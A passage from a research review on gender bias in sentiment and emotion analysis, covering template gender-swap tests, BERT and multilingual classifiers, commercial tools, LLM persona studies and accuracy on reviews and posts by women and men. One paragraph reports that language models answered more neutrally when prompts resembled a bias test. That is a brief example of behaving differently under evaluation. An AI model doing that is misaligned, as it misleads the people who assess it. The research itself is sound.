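| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

On valence, 31 of 36 submissions tended to score one gender higher, usually women. Anger and joy scores also tended to be higher for women, while fear scores tended to be higher for men. Many of these systems combined neural networks or older statistical methods with scores from sentiment lexicons. The results cover systems from 2018, and researchers have since used the corpus to test large language models, as in *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025).

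Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that the results fit some common stereotypes, such as that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. But the results fit only loosely. If the systems had learned that women are more emotional, sadness should lean clearly towards women, but it splits 18 to 16. Kadan and colleagues cite research in which people associate fear and sadness with women, and anger and pride with men. For anger and fear, most of the submissions with a significant difference showed the opposite pattern.

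The totals also mix different kinds of sentence. In "My uncle feels scared" the man is afraid, while in "My uncle made me feel scared" he frightens the speaker. A system could give men lower fear scores in the first kind of sentence and higher ones in the second, and these effects would partly cancel in its average.

The differences were usually small. In submissions with a significant result, the average gap was at most 0.03, but this figure is easy to misread because Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the pairs that favored women separately from those that favored men. Among the 22 valence submissions that leaned towards women, the gap averaged 0.023 in pairs where the female version scored higher and 0.013 in pairs where the male version did. If three quarters of the pairs were of the first kind, the net shift would be

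0.75 × 0.023 − 0.25 × 0.013 = 0.014

So these systems added a smaller constant amount, or offset, to sentences about women than the published averages suggest. The effect of an offset of even 0.03 on comparisons between groups is covered in a later section.

Some individual gaps were much larger. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report one of 0.34, a third of the scale, from changing a single word, and it is the largest they give. That figure must exclude the lowest-ranked system on one of the emotion tasks, which they left out of their plots and whose differences ranged from −1 to 1.

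In the four templates without emotion words, the gaps tended to be slightly larger. Over all 36 valence submissions, the average gap rose from 0.020 to 0.025 in pairs that favored women and from 0.014 to 0.017 in pairs that favored men. On the other tasks it rose by 0.003 at most. This may be because a word like "devastated" already pushes a score close to the end of the scale, where a gendered word has little room to move it further.

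Five valence submissions still showed a significant difference on these sentences. All five favored women, by an average of 0.039. The increase looks larger in this group partly because of a selection effect. The four templates yield only 44 pairs of scores, so the mean difference has to be more than six times as large, relative to the spread of the differences, to reach the same level of significance. That limits the group to systems whose scores depended strongly on gendered words.

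### Looking for the cause

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested their own simple baseline system, which learned only from the words in the competition's training tweets, without embeddings or lexicons. It gave sentences about men higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences about women higher scores for valence. These differences must have come from the labelled tweets, in which words for men evidently appeared more often alongside negative feelings. The organizers had collected the tweets by searching Twitter for emotion words and then had people label them. This is a common way to build a dataset, so other classifiers may well have learned similar associations.

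Some of the baseline's associations may be accidental. The valence task had only about 1,200 training tweets (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022, *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*). A word like "aunt" might occur in just a few of them, and a single very negative tweet could then determine its weight.

The training tweets can't be the whole explanation. The baseline gave men higher anger scores, but 21 submissions gave women higher scores and only 13 gave men higher scores. All the teams received the same training tweets, so in many systems the additional resources or the learning method must have reversed the difference.

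The study could not show which of these was responsible. Teams typically chose their own embeddings, lexicons and algorithms, so two systems with different biases usually differed in several ways. Kiritchenko and Mohammad would have needed details of every team's resources to identify the cause, and they left the question to later work.

In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) trained 63 classifiers to label film reviews as positive or negative. They started from seven pretrained language models, BERT and its relatives, and used three lists of gendered words. For each combination of model and list, they trained one classifier on the original reviews, one on reviews without the gendered words, and one on both a female and a male version of every review. They then swapped the gendered words in the test reviews and compared the scores.

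For the standard BERT model and the longest word list, deleting or balancing the gendered words in the film reviews barely changed the average size of a gap, which suggests that the reviews were not the main source of the bias. The average was 0.0056 with the original reviews, 0.0060 without gendered words and 0.0055 with balanced ones. The choice of pretrained model mattered more. Gaps were about half as large in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and about twice as large in ALBERT, another related model. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that most of the bias comes from the pretrained models.

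Their results are less clear about the net bias, which is what matters when comparing averages. In the basic version of RoBERTa, another of the seven models, the average preference for male versions was between 0.0016 and 0.0020 after training on the original reviews, but no more than 0.0002 in either direction after training on balanced ones. All five classifiers they list as having no significant bias were trained on balanced reviews. Pretraining may largely determine how strongly a classifier reacts to gendered words, while the labelled texts still affect which gender gets higher scores on average.

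### What it means to pass or fail

A system could pass Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test and still be sensitive to gender. On the four emotion tasks, the systems without a significant difference had the largest gaps, averaging between 0.040 and 0.049 in each direction, about twice those of most systems that failed. Swapping "she" for "he" raised some of their scores and lowered others, so the changes canceled out. Most of these systems were also inaccurate on the ordinary tweets. Passing doesn't require accuracy, since a program that gave every sentence a score of 0.5 would pass.

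The most accurate systems did no better on the test than submissions overall. Among the top five systems on each of the five tasks, three passed for anger, one for joy and one for sadness. Their pass rate was therefore 5 of 25, or 20%, compared with 24% for all submissions.

A system can fail the test even if its bias is small. With 1,584 pairs, a mean difference of about a tenth of the standard deviation is enough to be significant. If a system's differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, it can fail with a mean difference of 0.002, which is 0.2% of the scale.

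The t-test also treats the 1,584 pairs as independent evidence, but they all use the same ten word pairs. A system that scores "my mom" higher than "my dad" will probably do so in most of the 144 sentences where one replaces the other. A significant result is therefore good evidence about these ten pairs but much weaker evidence about gendered words in general.

The wording of the templates matters too. Seshadri and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the competition's valence data and tested it on the seven templates with emotion words. It scored male versions significantly higher in six of them, the opposite of what most of the 2018 systems did. They then wrote 40 variations with much the same meaning, for example changing "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". The result changed in 13 of the 40. In nine, the model no longer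 scored male versions significantly higher, in three it began to, and in one it switched to favoring female versions. The direction was fairly stable, since the model still favored men in 28 of the 40 variations, but whether a template counted as biased often depended on its phrasing. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, also criticizes the corpus for its small number of artificial templates and for covering only two genders.

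The corpus doesn't include correct scores for its sentences. If a system rates the anger in "She feels annoyed" at 0.52 and in "He feels annoyed" at 0.48, the corpus can't show whether the first score is too high or the second too low. A system that gave both sentences 0.9 would pass, even if that score were too high.

The test also assumes that swapping the gender should not change a system's prediction. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned this idea into a general measure of fairness that compares a classifier's predictions for a text before and after changing the group it mentions. The assumption is reasonable for "I saw my aunt in the market" but more debatable for "My husband made me feel terrified" and "My wife made me feel terrified". A reader might suspect greater physical danger from the husband, and the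 competition asked for the best estimate of the writer's state of mind.

A system that gives the sentence about the husband a higher fear score may therefore score individual tweets more accurately, but it would also inflate women's average fear score, since most people who mention a husband are women.

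## Later gender-swap tests: occupations, other languages and large language models

The 2018 test covered competition entries, English sentences and two genders. Researchers have since run gender-swap tests with sentences about jobs, in several other languages, and on commercial sentiment services and large language models. Most of these tools also score texts about women and men differently, usually by a few percent of the scale or less. Which gender scores higher varies by tool, and in one BERT classifier it depends on the job in the sentence.

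### Women and men in named jobs

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, tested factual sentences that express no feeling, such as "This woman is a pilot" and "This man is a pilot". They combined pairs of female and male nouns with 20 professions. Men hold most US jobs in five of these professions, such as truck driver and soldier, and women hold most in another five, such as nurse and secretary. The other ten are more mixed or have changed over time.

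They trained three classifiers on the same labelled phrases from film reviews. Each outputs the probability that a text is positive.

| Classifier | Accuracy on film reviews | Average score for women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the words in a text | 82.7% | +0.035 |
| BiLSTM (a neural network that reads words in sequence) with GloVe embeddings | 84.1% | +0.077 |
| BERT | 93.0% | −0.040 |

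All three differences are statistically significant. The two simpler classifiers favored women, which matches their training data, where phrases with a female noun had more positive labels on average. BERT learned from the same phrases but favored men. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suspect that this comes from BERT's pretraining, and later experiments by Jentzsch and Turan also suggest this.

BERT scored men higher on average over the 20 jobs, but the difference varied widely between jobs. The gap in favor of women was largest in sentences about pilots, and the gap in favor of men was largest in sentences about flight attendants, so BERT did not simply give higher scores to people whose job is typical of their gender. When the researchers replaced the job with "person", as in "This woman is a person", BERT scored women higher.

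The choice of nouns also affects the result. The largest gap was between "bachelor" and "spinster". Both words mean an unmarried person, but "spinster" also suggests a lonely old woman. In a test with 20 noun pairs, a single pair with a gap of −0.40 would shift the average by −0.02, half the difference that BERT showed.

Scores also varied by job, whatever the person's gender. "Truck driver" scored lowest in all three classifiers. "Secretary" scored high in the two simpler ones because the training data contained favorable reviews of the 2002 film *Secretary*. In BERT, better-paid jobs tended to score higher. As with "librarian" and "lawyer" in the Warriner ratings, these differences can skew comparisons when women and men write about different jobs, and a gender-swap test will not reveal the problem.

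Gaps are much smaller in longer texts with clear opinions. Jentzsch and Turan swapped the gendered words in real film reviews and found that 57 of their 63 classifiers scored the male and female versions significantly differently. The male versions scored higher in 41 of these and the female versions in 16. The average absolute gap was between 0.0016 and 0.0172.

Part of the reason may be the lack of room near the ends of the scale, as in the 2018 test. A small change in a classifier's internal sum z changes the probability p by about

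change in p = p × (1 − p) × change in z

Suppose replacing "man" with "woman" changes z by 0.16. If p is 0.5, it changes by 0.04. If the rest of a review is so enthusiastic that p is already 0.98, it changes by only 0.003. Emotionally neutral template sentences may therefore show a gendered word's effect on p near its maximum.

The direction of the gap can also change with the list of swapped words. Jentzsch and Turan trained some DistilBERT classifiers on reviews stripped of the gendered words they were about to test. When they swapped five pairs of pronouns, men's versions scored 0.0010 higher. Women's versions scored 0.0015 higher with 17 pairs of mostly family terms, and men's scored 0.0008 higher with 341 pairs of all kinds. These gaps are tiny but statistically significant with 25,000 test reviews.

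### Other languages

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, worked with native speakers to translate the Equity Evaluation Corpus templates into Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. For each of these languages and for English, they produced between 2,880 and 4,928 pairs of sentences that differ only in gender.

A literal translation would often have sounded odd. Chinese does not use "himself" as English does, so "found himself in a grim situation" became "was in a grim situation". In Spanish, many adjectives change with the person's gender, so swapping the gender can also change the emotion word: an angry man is "enfadado" and an angry woman "enfadada". A classifier that treats each spelling as a separate word may have learned different weights for the two forms, even if its weights for "he" and "she" are equal.

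For each language, the researchers trained classifiers on Amazon product reviews to predict one to five stars. The simplest was a support vector machine, a linear classifier that here used only the words in a review. The others were BERT models pretrained on that language and, except in Spanish, smaller "distilled" versions of them. The measure of bias was

bias = average of (stars for the male version − stars for the female version)

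so a negative number means that women get higher scores.

The classifiers without pretraining had the largest gaps in every language. The direction of the gaps varied, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report that the systems were often biased against men. They suggest that bias against men is more likely in sentiment analysis than in tasks such as sorting biographies by occupation. A model may associate men with prestigious jobs, which helps them in occupation sorting, but also with violence and aggression, which lowers their sentiment scores.

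English systems tended to have smaller gaps than those in the other four languages, although all used the same kind and amount of training data. But the English systems were also the most accurate. The classifiers without pretraining had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.53 in English and 0.38 in Japanese. A less accurate classifier may react more to incidental words, so the extra bias in Japanese may have nothing to do with gender in the language.

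The researchers treated gaps of up to about 0.12 stars in either direction as small, while stressing that this limit is arbitrary. A gap of that size could come from two very different patterns:

3 of 100 pairs change by four stars: 3 × 4 / 100 = 0.12

12 of 100 pairs change by one star: 12 × 1 / 100 = 0.12

Systems without pretraining tended to make fewer but larger changes, while BERT models made many smaller ones. In sentences about race or immigration, for example, the German system without pretraining repeatedly switched from "very positive" to "very negative", a four-star change, when the person's background changed. The two patterns have the same effect on a group's average, but four-star errors are worse for anyone who reads individual scores.

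Training one model on several languages does not necessarily reduce bias. *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023) used similar templates in Italian, Chinese, English, Hebrew and Spanish, with gender as one of four attributes. Differences between groups were larger when the sentiment training used several languages than when only the pretraining did.

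### Commercial tools and queer identities

Many analysts use ready-made tools instead of training a classifier. In *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023) tested six popular tools on 29,472 template sentences about people with different sexual and gender identities. The tools were machine-learning services from Google, Amazon and IBM, along with VADER, LIWC and AFINN (a lexicon that scores words from −5 to 5).

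Google and Amazon gave lower scores to sentences about queer women than to those about queer men:

| Tool and measure | Queer women | Queer men |
|---|---|---|
| Google, sentiment from −1 to 1 | −0.250 | −0.201 |
| Amazon, confidence that the text is positive, from 0 to 1 | 0.276 | 0.287 |
| Amazon, confidence that the text is negative, from 0 to 1 | 0.590 | 0.580 |

The averages are low because most of the emotion words in the templates are negative. IBM's scores for women were also slightly lower, but the difference was not significant. Replacing "woman" with "man" did not change the three lexicon tools' scores.

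Most of the valence systems in the 2018 test scored women higher, so the lower scores that Google and Amazon gave queer women reverse that pattern. Ungless and colleagues had predicted lower scores for queer women, partly because they read the 2018 test as showing bias against women. Not all of the results come from direct swaps. The female group includes terms such as "lesbian", "butch" and "dyke", and the male group includes "bear", "cub" and "twink", which are not counterparts. But Google also scored closely matched phrases lower for women, such as "bisexual woman" compared with "bisexual man".

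The tools did not consistently score transgender and non-binary people above or below others. IBM gave transgender women and men an average of −0.510, compared with −0.445 for queer people described as cisgender (not transgender) and −0.422 when the sentence didn't say whether they were. But it gave non-binary people −0.401, the highest of the four. Google also scored non-binary people slightly higher than queer cisgender people, at −0.212 compared with −0.230. Amazon's positive and negative confidence scores were both slightly lower for texts about non-binary people. An analyst therefore can't predict how a tool treats non-binary people from how it treats women and men.

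LIWC lowered scores for a different reason. It bases its scores on percentages of a text's words, so extra words reduce the share of emotion words. "This woman feels happy" contains one happy word in four, or 25%, while "This transgender bisexual woman feels happy" contains one in six, or 17%. Sentence length explained 22.5% of the variation in LIWC's tone scores. People usually mention an identity only if it differs from what readers would assume, so this effect lowers the scores of texts about minorities more often.

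Google's tool gave exactly the same scores with and without words such as "transgender", "gay", "queer" and "straight". Amazon's tool also ignored some identity words, though not the same ones. A neural network normally changes its output at least slightly when a word changes, so Ungless and colleagues suspect that the companies gave their systems lists of words to ignore.

If so, the correction is superficial. Rarer identity terms still changed the scores, and the gap between queer women and queer men remained. Ignoring a word can also remove useful context. "Sickening" is high praise in Black and Latino queer slang, but a system that ignores "queer" is less likely to recognize this. An analyst who tests such a tool only with common identity words may find gaps of exactly zero and wrongly conclude that it is unbiased.

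### Language models in the role of a woman or a man

Large language models can be tested differently from sentiment classifiers because they can answer questions about feelings. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five models (GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) to take on the role of a woman or a man, then asked for the main emotion they would feel in a given situation.

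The 7,586 situations came from a survey, published in 1994, in which people from 37 countries described events that had made them feel one of seven emotions. One example is "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". With three versions of the instructions, two genders and five models, this gave 227,580 answers. These are the counts for some of the most common emotions, after the researchers removed answers of more than one word:

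| Emotion | In the role of a man | In the role of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Disappointment | 5,567 | 6,441 |
| Regret | 3,631 | 2,611 |
| Hurt | 292 | 2,062 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |

All five models attributed anger more often to men and sadness more often to women, but the size of the gap varied. Llama 2 70B answered "anger" 3,270 times for men and 645 times for women, a ratio of about five to one. Mistral-7B answered "anger" 3,109 times for men and 2,608 times for women.

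The effect on valence is much smaller than on single emotions. Joy and pride make up 13.4% of the men's answers in the table and 14.3% of the women's. The models mostly replaced one negative emotion with another, or one positive with another. A study that used such a model to measure anger could therefore get badly wrong results, while a study of average valence would barely be affected.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested whether these differences matched how women and men really reacted to the events. They limited Llama 2 13B's answers to the survey's seven emotions and compared them with what the respondents had reported. The model predicted anger for men and sadness for women far more often than men and women reported them. In the role of a man, it detected 93% of the anger, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were correct. In the role of a woman, it detected only 49% of the anger,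 and 81% of its "anger" answers were correct. It detected 98% of the sadness in that role, but only 46% of its "sadness" answers were correct.

The models had to imagine a person's reaction instead of judging the feeling in a text, so this is not quite a test of sentiment analysis. The result still matters to analysts who mention the writer's gender in their prompts, because a prompt such as "A woman wrote this post. What does she feel?" could lead the model to fill gaps in the text with a stereotype.

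### Captions and sentences with only the gender changed

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to ordinary emotion analysis. They used 1,000 computer-written captions of photographs, each describing a person, what the person was doing and where. They made three versions of each caption, one about a man, one about a woman and one without gender, and asked six models to choose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

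To compare the versions, they used a chi-square test for each emotion:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Here the expected counts are those that would occur if gender made no difference. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. These were the results:

| Model | Emotions with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | doubt/confusion (7.49) |
| GPT-5 mini | none |
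| Mistral-7B | pleasure (7.28) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | anticipation (8.36), sensitivity (7.09) |
| DeepSeek | none |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | none |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models showed significant bias for at least one emotion, but only three of the six did. Even those results could easily be due to chance. The results table contains 155 tests, with none for DeepSeek on "sensitivity" because the model never chose it. About eight of these tests should reach the 0.05 level by chance alone, but only four did, and none would be significant with a Bonferroni correction.

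This does not prove that the models treat women and men alike, because the chi-square test ignores the pairing of the captions. Suppose a model assigns happiness to 400 of the women's captions and 380 of the men's. Treated as separate samples, these counts do not differ significantly (χ² is about 0.8). But if all 380 of the men's captions are counterparts of captions among the women's 400, then the label changed in 20 pairs, each time in favor of women. The probability of such a one-sided result by chance is about two in a million. A paired test, like the one Kiritchenko and Mohammad used in 2018, would have detected this difference.

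Herbert and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in Mistral-7B. Telling the model to disregard its gender bias changed little. Adding two example captions with the same emotions for a woman and a man increased the number of emotions with significant gender differences from one to five. Further training on 100 captions, each in a female and a male version with identical labels, left no significant differences. Because the model had only one significant difference to begin with, the success of the training is less informative than the failure of the examples.

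The closest match to the 2018 test comes from *No LLM is Free From Bias*, which used the Equity Evaluation Corpus to obtain emotion scores from four small models. For nine anger words, such as "irritated" and "furious", the average anger scores were:

| Model | Sentences about men | Sentences about women | Words with higher scores for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 51.3 | 47.6 | 3 of 9 |
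| Phi 3.5B | 63.9 | 64.0 | 5 of 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 47.3 | 7 of 9 |
| Llama 8B | 45.0 | 47.1 | 7 of 9 |

Most of TinyLlama's gap comes from the word "displeasing", which it scored at 67.1 for men and 43.5 for women. The researchers used a setting that makes the models' answers partly random, so some of the smaller gaps might disappear in a second run.

The Mistral and Llama models scored sentences about women slightly higher for anger, whereas Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that earlier versions associated angry reactions with men. The comparison is imperfect because the versions differ. The results could still be consistent, since a model that associates anger with men might rate the same angry word as more extreme when it describes a woman.

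### How the test affects the result

The way researchers prompt a language model can change the bias they measure. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models descriptions of people, such as someone with long hair or a moustache, and looked at whether the models would call the person "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction or just the beginning of a text.

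To compare two prompts, they added up the changes in the shares of the three pronouns and divided by two:

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If one prompt gives pronoun shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, and another gives 30%, 25% and 45%, the shift is ½ × (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.30. A shift of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means the model moved entirely to other pronouns. The average shift was around 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than giving an instruction.

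When a prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, the models used "they" more and "he" less. The models may have learned this from texts that discuss gender, which may use neutral pronouns more often. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models know they are being tested. Whatever the cause, a bias test can make a model look more neutral than it is in ordinary use. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two earlier tests by other researchers, the measured bias changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

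They also compared two ways of recording an answer. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and researchers can either read these probabilities or let the model produce a word and count the results. Counting words gave larger shifts. A small example with emotions shows why:

| Possible answer | Probability for a man | Probability for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.41 | 0.39 |
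| Sadness | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Other emotions | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the model always outputs its most probable word, it outputs "anger" for every such man and "sadness" for every such woman, although the probabilities differ by only 0.02. Counting words can also hide a difference, because if the probability of "anger" is 0.90 for men and 0.60 for women, the model outputs "anger" for both.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had their models give the most probable answer, allowed only one emotion, and put gender in the foreground of their prompts. Herbert and colleagues allowed several emotions and mentioned gender only as part of a longer description. These choices may explain much of why the first study found large gender gaps and the second found almost none, though the second also used newer models. Analysts who want average valence can reduce the effect of such choices by asking for a score on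 a fine scale, or by averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

### Current language models as sentiment raters

Searches for preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no gender-swap test in which current language models rate the valence of texts. Several 2026 studies test related judgments, and in most of them gender still affects the results.

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) asked nine models, including versions of GPT, Grok and DeepSeek, whether the behavior in a sentence was fair. The researchers wrote 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, varying the gender and pronouns. The most accurate model was 19.6% more likely to answer "fair" when the sentence described one non-binary person in the third person.

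*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on judging whether statements were true, changing only whether the speaker's job title was male, female or neutral. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of titles. The changes had no clear direction in some models, which would add noise to a comparison of averages, but favored one gender in others, which would shift the difference between those averages.

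*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It used GPT-4o to judge 19 features of persuasive messages, then repeated the analysis after replacing gendered words such as "woman" with neutral ones such as "human". The old and new findings had a rank correlation of 0.99. However, a rank correlation depends only on the order of the 19 results, so it would have been 1 even if the gendered words had raised all 19 by the same amount.

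None of these studies shows whether a current model gives "My sister missed her train" a higher valence than "My brother missed his train", or by how much. The 2026 results on fairness and truth make it unwise to assume that the gap is zero. A useful test would also separate the effects of names and pronouns, since both carry associations. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) does this with one of its profiles, which keeps the gender-neutral name Alex Wilson while only the pronouns change. Even a thorough swap test would not measure bias related to the author's gender, which is the subject of *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*.

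### Is the direction stable?

The valence results follow a loose pattern. Classifiers that rely mostly on the words in their labelled texts tend to give women higher scores, as did most valence systems in 2018 and the two simpler classifiers in the test with jobs. Pretrained models more often give men higher scores, as did BERT in the same test, most of Jentzsch and Turan's classifiers and the RoBERTa model that Seshadri and colleagues tested.

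The pattern is too unreliable to predict how a particular tool will behave. Sixteen of the pretrained classifiers for film reviews favored women, and the direction of BERT's bias changed when "person" replaced a job title. Google and Amazon can change their commercial services without notice, so their scores from the test published in 2023 may no longer apply. For language models, the direction also depends on whether they are asked how a person would react or what a text expresses.

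Take again a forum where 60% of women's posts but only 30% of men's are about women, with all other posts about men and both groups equally cheerful. With the offsets from the sentences about jobs, the measured gaps between female and male authors would be

BiLSTM: (0.60 − 0.30) × 0.077 = +0.023

BERT: (0.60 − 0.30) × (−0.040) = −0.012

Two researchers using classifiers trained on the same film reviews would reach opposite conclusions about whether women or men write more positively. The offsets would probably be smaller in real posts than in short template sentences, but their signs could still differ.

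## Accuracy on texts written by women and by men

To detect bias related to an author's gender, researchers need real texts by women and men, along with independent evidence of what each author felt. The largest such studies used English hotel and restaurant reviews and posts from a website for sharing moods. Sentiment tools made more errors on men's texts in both the reviews and the posts, though the gap in the reviews was small.

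### How gender can affect accuracy when a tool has only the text

The tools in these studies receive no information about the writer, so gender can affect their accuracy only through the writing, most obviously through how explicitly it expresses emotion. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed. Human annotators and five large language models then tried to identify the same emotions. Both did best on posts with plain wording, such as "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. Both did badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", whose writer had marked love, excitement and optimism. Averaged over the emotions, the models detected 50% of what the writers had marked, while human annotators who matched the writer in age group, gender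 and race detected 29%.

Explicitness leads to bias by author gender only if one gender writes more openly about feelings. Psychological research gives some reason to expect such a difference. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* cites findings that women express emotions, especially positive ones, more than men do, and that men report more difficulty describing their feelings to others.

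Vocabulary also affects accuracy. Earlier research suggests that men write more about the features of objects and women more about psychological and social matters. Men also swear more. A guest who writes "The shower was cold and they charged us twice" is clearly unhappy, but a lexicon may not score any of those words as negative. A lexicon that scores "damn" as negative will lower the score of "damn good burger".

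Trained classifiers can also learn a link between writing style and the labels in their training data. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, demonstrated this with tweets by women and men. The task was to decide whether a tweet mentioned another user, which has nothing to do with sentiment. The training data contained equal numbers of tweets with and without a mention, and equal numbers by women and men. But the researchers deliberately arranged that 80% of the men's tweets had a mention, compared with 20% of the women's. They never gave the classifier the authors' gender. These were its results on new tweets, half of which had a mention in each group:

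| | Tweets by men | Tweets by women |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a mention that the classifier missed | 13.1% | 23.0% |
| Tweets without a mention that it labelled as having one | 23.9% | 12.3% |
| All errors | 18.5% | 17.7% |
| Tweets it labelled as having a mention | 55.4% | 44.6% |

The classifier had evidently learned to associate a masculine style with a mention. Its overall accuracy was almost the same for women and men, yet it produced a gap of 11 percentage points where no real difference existed. A sentiment classifier could make the same kind of error if women wrote most of the joyful texts in its training data. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary datasets, since the 80% and 20% shares are extreme and the gap was small when the researchers balanced the training data within each group. But anyone who checks only overall accuracy would miss it.

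### Hotel and restaurant reviews

Online reviews include the reviewer's own rating, which researchers can compare with a tool's score. Mike Thelwall did this in two studies of TripAdvisor reviews by UK residents, with equal numbers of reviews at each rating.

This balance matters because women tend to give higher ratings. PsyPost's *Researchers discover surprising gender gap in online reviews on a gigantic scale* describes this pattern in 1.2 billion reviews on five platforms, including TripAdvisor. Some tools classify praise more accurately than complaints, and without the balance they would seem more accurate for women simply because women's reviews contain more praise.

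In *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, Thelwall (2018) tested SentiStrength, a lexicon program from Thelwall's own group, and found it less accurate on reviews written by men than on those written by women. Thelwall concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit. Adjusting the lexicon separately for women and men did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because the gender differences lie in words and phrases that a sentiment lexicon doesn't contain.

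When the study came out, the University of Wolverhampton warned companies that they could be getting "a distinctly female view of the world" (*Sentiment analysis software has female gender bias, research reveals*, 2018).

The second study, *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018), examined trained classifiers. It used reviews of three-star hotels, four-star hotels, all hotels together and restaurants. Thelwall trained support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, to predict a review's rating from its words and short phrases. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 reviews, with at most one from each reviewer.

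With 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels by both genders as training data, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.78 with women's ratings and 0.76 with men's. For a linear prediction, the typical error is

typical error = standard deviation of the ratings × √(1 − correlation²)

Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the typical error is about 0.88 rating points for women and 0.92 for men. The phrase "a distinctly female view" overstates a difference of about 0.03 points, at least for these classifiers. A company reading a few hundred reviews to find out whether guests like its breakfast would hardly notice the difference.

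Classifiers trained only on men's reviews were still more accurate on women's reviews than on men's, so a shortage of men's writing in the training data can't explain this gap. Classifiers were more accurate on women's reviews for almost all combinations of product, training data and sample size.

Training on one gender did help a little when the number of reviews was fixed. Thelwall made 14 such comparisons for each gender:

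| Reviews to score | Training on the same gender was best | Training on the other gender was worst |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Men's | 7 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

But splitting the data by gender halves the amount available for training, and that loss outweighed the benefit every time. For example, a classifier trained on 1,000 reviews by men was always less accurate on men's reviews than one trained on 2,000 reviews by both genders.

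Telling a language model the age, gender and race of a text's author doesn't help much either. When Li and colleagues added this information to their prompts, the accuracy scores changed by a statistically significant amount, but the median F1 score was 0.40 with or without it.

Thelwall inferred the reviewers' gender from their first names, so the real TripAdvisor gap may be slightly larger than the measured one. Thelwall kept only names that belonged to one gender at least 90% of the time in the 1990 US census. If 10% of the people in each group belonged to the other, the measured gap would be about 80% of the real one (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). The method also excluded about 70% of the data, including reviewers with nicknames or gender-neutral names, who may write differently from the rest.

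The correlation may also be lower for men because their ratings depend more on things they leave out of their reviews. If a man gives a hotel two points because of the price but writes only about the view, no tool could recover his rating from the text. Under either explanation, an analyst measures men's opinions less accurately, but a better tool would help only if those opinions are in the text.

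Thelwall expects mixed-gender samples to overrepresent women's opinions, and suggests correcting for the sentiment that tools miss in men's texts. But a constant error doesn't change a correlation, so correlations can't show whether the tools score men's texts too high or too low on average.

### Posts labelled by their authors

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) is the largest test of bias by author gender. It uses posts from TalkLife, a social media platform where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The hypotheses and tests were preregistered, meaning they were recorded before the analysis. The preregistration lists two opposite predictions. Machine learning often works worse for women because training data contains less about them, so the tools might make more errors on women's posts. But if men express their feelings less clearly,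 the tools should make more errors on men's posts.

TalkLife supplied 6.6 million posts from 2011 to 2019. The researchers chose 16 of its 64 mood tags, such as "lonely", "furious" and "excited". They grouped these into five emotions (sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness) and then into positive and negative sentiment. They removed very short and very long posts, as well as posts by people whose gender was not recorded as female or male, which left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people.

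The preregistered part covered nine tools. Three were the lexicon-based VADER, NRC Emotion Lexicon and LIWC, and six were neural classifiers from the same family as BERT. The researchers converted each tool's output to positive, negative or neutral and defined two kinds of error. A valence error is a label of the opposite valence, such as "positive" for a post that its author tagged as sad. A salience error is a "neutral" label for a post with an emotional tag. A worked example in the study implies these formulas:

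valence error = opposite labels / (opposite labels + correct labels)

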